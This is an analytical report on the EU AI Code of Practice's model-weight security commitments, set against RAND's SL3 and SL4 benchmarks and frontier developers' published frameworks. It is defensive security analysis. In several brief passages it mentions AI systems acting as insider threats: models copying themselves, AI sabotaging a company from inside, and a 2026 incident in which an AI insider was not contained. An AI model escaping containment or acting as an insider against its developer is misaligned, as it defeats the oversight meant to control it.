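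### Appendix 4 beside the SL3 benchmark

Appendix 4 pairs each security objective with a specific control. For example, a Signatory keeps a registry of the places that hold the parameters so that it can account for every copy. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes all the controls from SL1 and SL2 as well as its own. In the table, "stronger" means that RAND first lists the control at SL4.

| Control | RAND's SL3 benchmark | Appendix 4 of the Code | The Code compared with SL3 |
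|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the parameters | A few centrally managed locations; several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy | A registry of all devices and locations; alerts when someone copies parameters to an unmanaged device | Weaker |
| Encryption | At least 256-bit in storage, with managed keys | At least 256-bit in storage and transport, with keys on a security chip | Matched |
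| Network login | 802.1x, a protocol that checks devices before they join a network | 802.1x | Matched |
| Dedicated machines | Machines that hold parameters or their keys run nothing less secure and serve no other organisation | – | Absent |
| Interfaces to the parameters | Staff can't read parameters directly unless they work on an isolated network | Hardened interfaces, for example with output limits; a limited number of people may have unhardened access | Weaker |
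| Approval by two people | At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code | – | Absent |
| Staff screening | Background checks on all employees; extensive screening every six months for those with access | Background checks on employees and contractors who have access or might get it | Weaker |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks) | A well-funded, elite outside team with access to the code and employee credentials | Frequent red-teaming "as appropriate"; no outside team required | Weaker |
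| Suppliers | Must match the company's own security if they could reach sensitive material | – | Absent |
| Independent layers of security | Two | – | Absent |
| Confidential computing | Not until SL4 | "As appropriate" | Stronger |
| Integrity testing of staff | Not until SL4 | Periodic | Stronger |

Many of the Code's controls apply to "unreleased" parameters, a term it doesn't define. Given how long Commitment 6 lasts, the term is best read as covering every model whose parameters the public can't download, including models already on sale through a website or app.

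The missing second layer is probably the most serious gap. At SL3, RAND assumes that attackers may know a software flaw that the company doesn't, so each layer has to hold even if the other fails completely. Testers count the failure of either layer as a failure of the whole system. If each layer independently stops 80% of attacks, one layer lets through 20% and two let through 4%.

Appendix 4 of the Code mentions "output rate limiting" without giving a figure, but how much protection a limit provides depends heavily on the figure. One of RAND's options lets researchers run any code they like on the server that holds the parameters, but caps what can leave it, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour. Removing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 285 years. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the data, partly because heavily compressed models still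 work well, and removing that much would take about 29 years. A cap of 100 megabytes a second is also an output limit, but it would let a terabyte out in under three hours. The AI Office could still object that such a cap does nothing to reduce the risk of someone extracting the parameters, which is the Code's objective.

The Code also lets the provider decide how many people have access to the parameters. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code under an output cap, 50 to work with the parameters directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its parameters unless it reduces access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The drafters of the Code would therefore have struggled to defend any particular number.

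Appendix 4 demands less outside review than even SL2. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires an accredited outside organisation to review the system and try to break into it before the company considers it secure. Appendix 4 requires independent external reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the provider will presumably be the first to judge whether it is.

Other parts of the Code require access that RAND would restrict. Under Appendix 3, providers must give evaluators, including independent outside ones, adequate access to the model. This may include its gradients, the signals that developers use to adjust a model during training. RAND would let trusted researchers work with gradients but would bar third-party services from accessing the parameters. It also warns that an engineer who can freely choose how to score the model's errors could easily use the scores to work out the parameters.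 A provider can satisfy both documents by giving outside evaluators a constrained interface. Appendix 3 also requires suitable security for evaluations.

### Whether Appendix 4 is enough

A company might argue that the gaps in the table don't matter. Appendix 4 introduces its controls as those to implement "in order to meet the Security Goal", which could mean that a company meets its goal by implementing them all.

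Measure 6.2 counts against this reading. It requires appropriate mitigations to meet the goal, "including" those in Appendix 4, and the Code uses that word to introduce a minimum. Appendix 4.5 also requires Signatories to obtain assurance that their mitigations meet the goal, which would be pointless if the measures listed in Appendix 4 guaranteed it.

RAND describes each benchmark as the estimated minimum for a system at that level. If RAND's experts are right, a provider that takes only the measures in Appendix 4 won't stop the attackers its security goal must cover. The experts disagreed about the details of SL3, and some wanted to remove a few measures, so a provider that lacks one or two of them may have a good justification. A provider with neither a second layer of security nor two-person approval would need a much better one.

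### "As appropriate", alternatives and staging

Appendix 4 attaches the phrase "as appropriate" to five controls: encryption, confidential computing, external reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). The phrase gives providers less freedom than it seems to, because Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" in the Glossary as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under that definition, a provider must use confidential computing if it works for the model and the risk of theft would otherwise be too high. The definition doesn't mention cost or convenience, although a provider could still appeal to the principle of proportionality.

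Recital (a) adds that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The Glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice, and RAND describes SL2 as mostly industry best practice, so a frontier provider at SL2 would find it hard to argue that it has done enough. However, a recital isn't a commitment, and the provider could argue that "often" doesn't cover its case.

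A provider may also replace a specific control in Appendix 4 if the replacement achieves the same objective and the provider justifies it in the Model Report. For instance, it could omit the registry of copies if its hardware allowed the parameters to be stored only on three known machines. RAND accepts substitutes too, but its benchmark often includes a number or a frequency to judge them against. The Code's objectives are vaguer, and eight of the 25 require only a "reduction" of some risk, which almost any control achieves to a small degree. The duty to meet the Security Goal therefore matters more than the wording of the objectives.

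Under the Code, a provider can have less than SL3 protection during early training without being in breach. RAND's benchmark has no equivalent staging, since a system either has the SL3 controls or doesn't.

When each stage of security is due depends on the model's capabilities, not on the progress of the provider's security projects. Suppose a company starts training a model in January and expects it to become dangerous in June, but needs eight months to build a second layer of security. It has to start building before it starts training, or delay training. RAND similarly advises companies that need several levels within a few years to identify the slow measures and start on them early.

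The AI Office can check for such delays. Under Measure 1.1, a provider's risk framework must describe the security mitigations it would need at each risk tier, alongside its forecasts of the next tier. If a model reaches a tier before the planned mitigations are in place, the provider can't easily describe the delay as staging.

### What a goal covering states would add

A Security Goal that covers routine state operations requires SL4 on RAND's scale. Appendix 4 includes two SL4 controls, integrity testing and confidential computing. RAND's version of confidential computing is stricter because it also requires the chip to withstand physical attacks and to run only audited code that can output the model's answers but never its parameters.

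These are the main controls in RAND's SL4 benchmark that Appendix 4 doesn't list:

- Storage of the parameters in a physically separate setup, with only a few defined connections to the outside.
- A hardware limit on everything that leaves this setup, for example 5% of the size of the parameters per year across all connections.
- Special hardware for each outside connection, too simple to run arbitrary programs.
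- Monitoring logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing.
- A waiting period, such as 24 hours, before changes to the code that handles the parameters take effect, so that colleagues have time to block them.
- Four independent layers of security.
- A security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-level attackers.
- Vetting of investors, who might otherwise put pressure on the company to weaken its security.

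Some of these controls affect where a company can keep its models. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't provide the necessary isolation, and it ruled out any cloud arrangement that doesn't keep the company's hardware in at least a separate room. A provider that rents its computers may therefore need a different contract or a different building to reach SL4.

Appendix 4 is the same whichever attackers a provider names in its security goal. Of two providers that implement only the appendix, the one that names state attackers will therefore be much further from its goal than the one that names only criminals and insiders. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 benchmark sufficient against all attackers, but that is an argument for implementing the whole benchmark, which goes well beyond Appendix 4.

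### How SL3 disappeared from the text

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, named no security level. The only attackers it mentioned under security were insiders, and screening for them was one of several measures providers "could" take. It made security proportional to the severity of the risk, and the drafters asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply at each tier.

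A month later, the same group published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which did name a level. Signatories would have to protect their models against well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The draft encouraged signatories to meet SL4 or above if they expected "state-level adversaries" to try to steal a model. The drafters explained that they had specified a level they believed was appropriate because people had asked for more concrete mitigations, and that they expected feedback on it.

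METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for an imaginary AI developer, draws primarily on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 11 March 2025. Under this policy, the developer promises to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal", and at least SL4 when it reasonably foresees attackers of RAND's OC4 class.

METR wrote the sample in its own words, and no lawyer checked it against the Code, so it is only indirect evidence of the third draft's wording. But its promises on SL3 and on states follow the second draft so closely that METR probably took them from the third draft.

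| Text | Attackers | RAND level | State-sponsored attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Insiders only, as an optional subject of screening | None | Not mentioned |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Well-resourced non-state actors and insiders | In line with the SL3 benchmark | SL4 or above encouraged if the provider expects them |
| METR's sample, based on the third draft of March 2025 | Well-resourced non-state adversaries and insiders, including AI systems | At least the SL3 goal | At least SL4 if the developer reasonably foresees them |
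| Final Code, July 2025 | The ten-person outsider, insiders and other expected threat actors | None; RAND's report is an example of guidance | Not named |

The final Code still covers the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, but it no longer names SL3. The wording in METR's sample may show an intermediate step. A provider is "in line with" the SL3 benchmark if it follows a list of measures, but meeting the SL3 goal requires achieving a result, as does meeting the final Code's "Security Goal".

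The final text omits other requirements from the second draft. That draft covered unreleased algorithmic insights as well as weights, required dedicated machines for weights and frequent reviews by an accredited outside party, and tied most of its measures to technical standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST 800-53. But the final text also adds requirements for zero-trust architecture (which treats no user or device as safe by default), integrity testing of staff, and sandboxes to stop models from copying themselves.

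The final Code gives no reason for dropping SL3. In the second draft, the drafters explained their changes in notes after the commitments, but the final chapter has no such notes. Neither the final chapter nor the European Commission's announcement of the third draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), names anyone who objected to SL3.

A likely reason is that the chairs wanted flexibility. According to the Commission's announcement, they stressed the need to balance clear commitments with room to adapt as technology evolves. In the second draft, they had already argued that a fixed set of safety mitigations might become outdated or even counterproductive. RAND's benchmark would also have been an awkward legal requirement, since RAND expected to have to correct it over time. Providers may also have lobbied against a fixed level, but that is a guess.

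In the second draft, SL4 was for providers that "expect to face attempts" at theft by states. The final Code's phrase "other expected threat actors" appears in the same place, after non-state outsiders and insiders, and may well be a shortened version of that sentence. If so, the drafters had state-sponsored attackers in mind.

The drafting history modestly favours including states when a provider expects them to attack. A company could cite against this that the second draft only encouraged protection against states, and that the drafters then removed the word "state-level". But the drafters also moved expected attackers from an encouragement into a list that is a required minimum under the Glossary. This history can't settle the matter, because Signatories agreed to the final text, not the drafts.

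### What remains of RAND in Measure 7.3

RAND's report now appears only in Measure 7.3, which lists what a provider must document in its Model Report. The provider has to describe its Security Goal, all its security mitigations and how they meet the goal. This includes "the extent to which they align with" relevant international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report".

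A provider doesn't have to follow RAND's benchmark, or even discuss it if the provider compares its security with another relevant standard. It can also report that its security only partly aligns with RAND's benchmark. But since the Code's description of outside attackers comes from RAND, RAND's benchmark is the most direct comparison. A provider that reports falling far short of SL3 will have to explain how it can still stop the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop.

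METR's early sample shows what more precise commitments look like. Its imaginary developer must meet SL3 before it develops a model with dangerous hacking or weapons abilities, and SL4 or higher before it develops one that could largely automate AI research. The developer also candidly admits that measures for SL4 and above "have not yet been developed". METR (2025) has since revised the sample to follow the final Code.

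### Naming SL3 and reaching it

A provider can honestly name SL3 as its goal before reaching that level, because Measure 6.1 concerns the attackers that its security is "intended" to stop. Measure 6.2 requires the provider to meet the goal, but lets it do so in stages while its models are less capable.

Readers thus can't tell from the phrase "our goal is SL3" how secure the company is today. Even having every control in the SL3 benchmark wouldn't prove that the company had reached SL3, and it may not need all of them. For example, RAND includes fake copies of the weights as bait for intruders, but acknowledges that many experts think such traps are ineffective.

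Outsiders can't easily check any of these claims. RAND calls it "a challenging and even controversial task" to judge which real systems meet its requirements, and it didn't assign a level to any named developer in its 2024 report. Many of its experts said organisations had already put many of the measures in place, especially those for the lower levels. But RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gave researchers full access to the weights. A company that used such software on its main models, without isolating it from the network, didn't meet the SL3 benchmark.

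Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, but named no companies, and the estimate is now more than a year and a half old. Developers may have improved their security a lot since then, but attackers' tools have improved too, so the controls that RAND listed in 2024 may no longer stop the kind of gang they were meant to stop.

The incidents of 2026 give only partial evidence of whether the companies meet SL3. SL3 requires suppliers whose products could expose sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself. Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software, which suggests that Anthropic fell short of this requirement, but a second layer of security may have protected the weights. In the July incident, OpenAI failed to contain an AI insider, but SL3 concerns the theft of weights, and there is no sign that the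 agents took any.

The kind of red-teaming that RAND describes for SL3 would provide much better evidence. An expert outside team would get the system's code and an employee's login, try to steal the weights, and report how far it got. The AI Office may see such results before the public does, because Measure 7.4 requires providers to include any available reports from independent security reviews in the Model Report, subject to confidentiality. But a provider that considers its own experts adequate doesn't have to commission an outside review, so it may have no report to include.

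## Which attackers Signatories say they defend against

A Signatory writes its own Security Goal, but the AI Office will judge its security partly against what other providers do. In their main public documents from 2026, Google and OpenAI describe protection against insiders, and Anthropic plans to monitor insiders more closely. None of the three unilaterally promises to stop states from stealing its current models. The companies may have told the AI Office more than they have published.

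### How other providers' practice enters the Code

The Glossary defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary, whether it relies on best practice, the state of the art or something even more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at the time. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

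None of these terms appears in Measure 6.1, so they affect which attackers a goal must cover only indirectly. Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate" mitigations. Commitment 1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a Signatory explains how it manages systemic risk. If leading providers plan for state attackers at a certain level of capability, a provider that plans only for criminals at that level will struggle to call its Framework state-of-the-art.

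Suppose ten providers are subject to the Code's security commitment. Nine defend only against criminals and insiders, and the tenth also defends against routine state operations. Best practice depends on what providers accept, so it is probably what the nine do. The tenth provider's security could still be the state of the art, even though no other provider matches it. The Code's recitals expect Signatories to "often" need at least the state of the art, so one of the nine can't justify a weak goal just by pointing to the other eight.

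The state of the art also includes research, so RAND's design for highly secure data centres could be part of it even if no provider has built such a centre. Not every provider would have to build one, because an appropriate measure must also be necessary for the risk at hand.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies, including what they promise about the security of model weights. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches company practices to the Code's measures. Such comparisons are a good place to start, but best practice is still hard to establish because the comparisons depend on what companies choose to publish.

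### Why a public document may leave out the goal

Under Measure 1.4, a Signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its Framework within five business days of confirming it. The Signatory must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, so the AI Office should have it about a week before release. The Security Goal goes into the Model Report. EU confidentiality rules protect what Signatories send.

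A company has good reason to publish less than this, because a precise list of the attackers it can't stop would help those attackers. Its Security Goal may therefore cover state attackers even if its public documents don't mention them.

The public documents also have different purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, is both its public summary for the Code and its framework under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and separate company documents cover legal requirements that go further. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also the company's own policy, but Google doesn't appear to have a separate one for regulators, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI.

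The table gives what each company has published. "None" means that the document names no such attacker or level.

| Company | Document | Attackers named | Attackers excluded | RAND level | What triggers more security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | No list for current protections; recommendations for the whole industry extend to top-tier states and the most privileged insiders | None in the current rules; the May 2025 version excluded targeted state attacks and sophisticated insiders | SL4, only as a recommendation for the industry | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons; automation of research |
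| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Insiders | None | None | Not specified |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders | None formally, but it considers stronger security against states unwarranted for cyber capabilities | SL2+, SL3 and SL4 | Large acceleration of AI research (SL3); full automation of it (SL4) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups; insiders | None | None | High or critical risk in a tracked capability |
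| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Malicious actors in general | None | None | A critical capability threshold |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025, since updated | A motivated non-state actor | None | None | Not specified |
| Mistral | No full public framework by June 2026 | – | – | – | – |

### Google: RAND's levels, with a new one in between

Google still ties its capability thresholds to RAND's levels. These thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, are the points at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Earlier versions of its framework recommended SL2 for models that reach a threshold for misuse. In April 2026 Google raised this to "Security Level 2+", its own level, which adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors" to SL2.

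Those are almost exactly the two classes of attacker that the Code defines. Google's examples of extra measures include dedicated insider risk teams, background checks on people with sensitive access, and checking training data for tampering. Google also mentions red-teaming that simulates "Advanced Persistent Threat" groups, which are skilled and patient hackers, many of whom work for governments. Google may therefore test its defences against state methods, even though it says the level protects against non-state attackers.

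It is doubtful whether SL2+ is enough for the Code. Google says it follows RAND's goals and principles, not RAND's lists of measures, so if SL2+ reliably stopped crime syndicates and insiders, it would already meet RAND's goal for SL3, and Google would have little reason to give it a lower name. Google also says its SL3 may add measures to prevent unilateral access and data extraction, which suggests that SL2+ may not include them, or not to the same standard. Google could reply that SL2+ is meant to stop the same attackers, but with somewhat less certainty. The Code would then require Google to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

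For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google argues that the people who would gain most from a stolen model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to carry out a theft at the level of RAND's OC3. This is a reasonable point about who would use the model, but a capable gang could steal the weights and sell them to a terrorist group or publish them. The Code's minimum also covers the ten-person team whether or not it wants a weapon for itself.

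Google accepts that a model which greatly assists cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but it recommends only SL2+. Its reasons are that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, and that stronger security would slow innovation.

That argument is about whether protection is worth its cost. The first question under Measure 6.1 is which attackers a provider expects, and Google has partly answered it for states. Google could still argue that the risk is acceptable without stronger protection, because better defences among potential victims reduce the harm a thief can cause. But those defences take time to spread, and a state that steals a model in secret can use it before the victims know they need to adapt.

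Google's higher levels depend on how much a model can contribute to AI research:

- It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. It doesn't recommend more because it expects the acceleration to come from models combined with workflows, which makes the weights alone less valuable.
- It recommends SL4 once a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It adds that the whole frontier AI field must adopt this level.

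Google can accept a lower level of security than these recommendations if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company did this, each could justify its security by pointing to the others, and none would have to be the first to raise it. Under the Code, such a comparison might show best practice, but not that the risk of theft is acceptable.

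Google treats a model that reaches none of the thresholds as an acceptable risk and recommends no security level for it. This leaves another gap if the model still counts as one with systemic risk under the AI Act, because the Code's minimum then applies to it. Google notes that its actual security may commonly exceed its recommendations, so the gap may be more in the document than in Google's defences.

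In their review, the GovAI staff member welcomes SL2+, particularly for its attention to insiders, but finds that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement with little external accountability. For example, Google doesn't specify when it would involve outside experts or what information it would give them.

### Anthropic: the 2025 exclusions and what replaced them

In 2025 Anthropic published an unusually explicit list of the attackers covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protection it then required for its more dangerous models. The standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the list.

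Anthropic put three groups outside the standard:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example through new methods of attack or compromised insiders;
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state;
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state has compromised.

It expected further testing to confirm that its models wouldn't meaningfully increase the first two groups' ability to do harm. That reason gets weaker as models improve.

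Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders just before it began to use the standard. Until May 2025, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 then excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic still promised controls against "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from insiders without access to systems that process model weights. The excluded group therefore included insiders with access to those systems, who are best placed to steal a model.

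Anthropic gave two reasons, which it keeps in the current policy's changelog. First, it said the danger from biological and similar weapons came mainly from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets around the safeguards) was more likely to allow this than theft. The few employees who could steal a model therefore added little to the risk. Second, it said the danger from automated AI research was mostly that AI systems would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

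One theft can have larger consequences than the first reason implies. An employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards, and the company can't fix this the way it could fix a jailbreak. Neither reason would work well under the Code, because its examples of insiders include senior researchers, many of whom need access to the systems that Anthropic's definition left out.

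Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes alongside its version history, did address the risk from employees. They included requiring several people to approve access to weights, a structured insider threat programme and red-teaming that simulates attacks by insiders. These controls can also stop some sophisticated insiders, though Anthropic didn't promise that they would.

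Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, no longer contains the list of attackers or the exclusions as operative rules. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls", but it hasn't promised to stop the attackers it used to exclude. The new wording doesn't show whether its protection against them has changed.

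Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it thinks the industry would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use.

Anthropic's recommendations for automated research are more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that stealing its model wouldn't make even users backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The same applies to malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, and Anthropic wants controls that apply even to a company's chief executive. Anthropic itself plans ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development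 and use AI to search the logs for threats from human and AI insiders.

Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped to build stronger protection while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies this collective action problem as the main justification for the rewrite.

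Anthropic makes an exception if it is clearly ahead with a model that meets its threshold for automated research. It would then delay development and deployment as needed until it could argue, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk was contained. That could amount to a promise of SL4, but only while Anthropic believed it had a significant lead.

The collective action argument is a poor answer to Measure 6.1, though it may be good policy, because a competitor's weak security makes Anthropic a less attractive target only if the competitor's models are just as good.

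Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, "including well-resourced state actors".

The Security Goal that Anthropic has given the AI Office may well be stricter than its voluntary policy. Since the end of 2025, Anthropic has had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. When it announced the framework, Anthropic said that it covers the protection of model weights but did not name any attackers. In its earlier statement on signing the Code, Anthropic presented its then-recent change to the attackers in scope as an example of the flexibility that good policies need, which suggests that it saw no conflict between its exclusions and the Code.

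The 2025 list had the advantage of being specific enough for outsiders to dispute whether the company was keeping its promise. The critical post argued that the promise to stop corporate espionage teams must cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It also argued that employees of Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses didn't count as "insiders", so the exclusion for sophisticated insiders couldn't apply to them. The dispute shows why a provider should state whether it counts its suppliers' staff as insiders.

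### OpenAI: a summary for the Code without an outside attacker

OpenAI's document has the closest connection to the Code, since the company publishes it as the summary of its Safety and Security Framework, but it contains much less about attackers than the other two. OpenAI names insider threats and lists measures against them, such as screening employees and contractors and watching for unusual activity. Under the same heading, it lists running models in a sandbox with restricted outgoing connections, which seems to treat models as possible insiders too, though OpenAI doesn't call them that.

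On outside attackers, OpenAI says only that it protects its assets from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". It mentions neither criminal groups nor states, and it cites general security standards such as ISO 27001 instead of a RAND level. Following these standards is useful evidence that a company manages security systematically, but it doesn't show whether the company's defences would stop ten professionals with EUR 1 million.

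OpenAI defines risk tiers for its models. In the highest tier for cyber offence, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal. The public summary doesn't link this tier to a stronger class of thief or a higher level of security. The full Framework should give more detail, because Measure 1.1 requires it to describe the security mitigations for each tier.

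OpenAI already has a model that seems to reach the highest tier in the summary for the Code. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, a separate and older policy. Its description of that threshold is very close to that of the highest tier. A state would have obvious reasons to want such a model, so the full goal should address state attackers, or at least explain why OpenAI doesn't expect them.

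The Preparedness Framework doesn't settle which attackers OpenAI defends against either. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, the framework's appendix on security for highly capable models consisted mostly of principles and themes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The rewrite would be a natural place to name the attackers.

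### Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral

Microsoft's 2025 framework is close to the Code's minimum. It calls for security that protects high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. For critical-risk models, Microsoft promises its highest level of protection but acknowledges that security practices need further work to be good enough. Amazon promises measures against unauthorised access to a model's weights once the model reaches a critical threshold, but does not divide attackers into classes.

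Both documents came out in February 2025, five months before the final Code. They are evidence of what the companies thought reasonable at the time, but poor evidence of any goals the companies have since given the AI Office.

xAI's framework of August 2025 came out after the Code. It promised security sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That phrase leaves out states, and it is unclear whether it includes employees. xAI has since published a fuller framework, so the old wording shouldn't be used to judge its current goal.

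Mistral is the only one of the seven for which the table lists no attackers. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) advised Mistral to "publish a full safety framework and governance structure", based on evidence collected up to 3 June. Mistral signed the Code, but it needs a Security Goal only if it provides a model with systemic risk, and even then it would not have to publish the goal.

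### What independent assessments measured

Most independent assessments grade a company's whole approach to risk, so a good grade doesn't mean the company's security covers strong attackers. The Future of Life Institute published the comparison that most closely matches the Code in November 2025. It set company documents beside Measures 6.1 and 6.2, among others, but didn't grade the documents.

The institute found that Anthropic clearly defined which attackers were in and out of scope, while OpenAI gave only illustrative examples of safeguards. Google named RAND levels but didn't specify the measures for reaching them. The institute criticised xAI for safety mitigations that weren't connected to its risk thresholds. These findings are based on 2025 documents, most of which the companies have since replaced. Anthropic has become less explicit about its attackers and Google more explicit,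 so the institute might well rank Google above Anthropic on this point today.

The institute's *AI Safety Index* is newer but broader. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks and cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks.

| Company | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
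|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Mistral | F |

The Future of Life Institute concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. None of the index's 37 indicators specifically covers protecting weights or choosing attackers, so OpenAI could get its grade with a public summary that names no outside attacker. The index doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon.

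*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used 65 stricter criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The 12 frameworks it assessed in 2025 scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The study notes that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but it also found commitments too vague to hold companies to. Anthropic scored highest even though its policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders and targeted state attacks. An explicit exclusion may even raise a company's score if the criteria reward clarity.

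A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of how well AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. If that is still true, a provider that only matches its competitors may meet the Code's definition of best practice and still have security too weak for its own Security Goal.

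## Writing a Security Goal and judging one

A Security Goal can be short. Most of the work goes into deciding which attackers belong in it, how strong they are and when the list has to change. The Code does not prescribe a procedure for these decisions, but a provider can reuse much of what it must produce for other Measures.

### Six steps for the provider

A provider should start by checking whether Commitment 6 applies to the model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* exempts a model only if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model that anyone can download, so a model that equals the best downloadable one is not exempt. Under the Glossary, this comparison is between single model versions, so a provider can't combine one open model's hacking ability with another's knowledge of biology to show that its own model is inferior.

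Keeping a model in-house may not avoid the duty either, because the AI Act may still cover models that a company never releases publicly (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Under Commission guidelines, which METR quotes in its sample framework, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training. So the provider needs a goal before that run starts, even if it then introduces the protection in stages.

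Next, the provider lists attackers under the three classes in Measure 6.1. It already has to write scenarios of how its model could cause harm. For each scenario, it can ask who would want the parameters and who might steal them for that person.

The provider then needs to describe each attacker on the list, including how many people are involved, how much time and money they have, which tools they use, and what access they start with. For insiders, it should give the number of people acting together and what their access lets them do. It should also settle the points the Code leaves unclear, such as whether the outsiders' pay counts toward the EUR 1 million, whether they have today's AI tools, and whether a cloud company's technicians are insiders. Otherwise, the provider could choose the most convenient answer after a theft.

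The fourth step is to decide whether to expect state-sponsored attackers and, if so, whether to plan for their top-priority operations as well as their routine ones. The provider should record its evidence, the date and what would change its decision, because Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep track of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request.

Protection against state attackers slows research, so the head of research shouldn't be the only person who decides that this protection is unnecessary. One way to satisfy Measure 8.1, on responsibility for systemic risk, includes appointing an executive who monitors that risk and doesn't run research or products. That executive would be a good person to approve any exclusion of attackers from the Security Goal.

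The fifth step is to link the goal to the capability tiers in the provider's risk framework, by stating which attackers each tier adds. Measure 4.1 requires these tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The provider also has to forecast when the model will reach the next tier, and it should choose its planning date carefully, because the model may reach the tier before the new protection is ready. Suppose the provider estimates a 10% chance of reaching the tier by March, 50% by June and 90% by December. If the protection is ready in June, there is a 50% chance that the model will already have reached the tier, compared with 10% if it is ready in March.

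Finally, the provider should name the events that will make it reopen the goal. These could include:

- a model reaches a new tier, or the forecast date for one moves closer;
- someone attacks the provider or the developer of a similar model, even if the attack fails;
- attackers get much better tools;
- a government warns that a state is targeting AI developers;
- the provider gives a model more access to its own systems;
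- a downloadable model catches up, which may justify a weaker goal.

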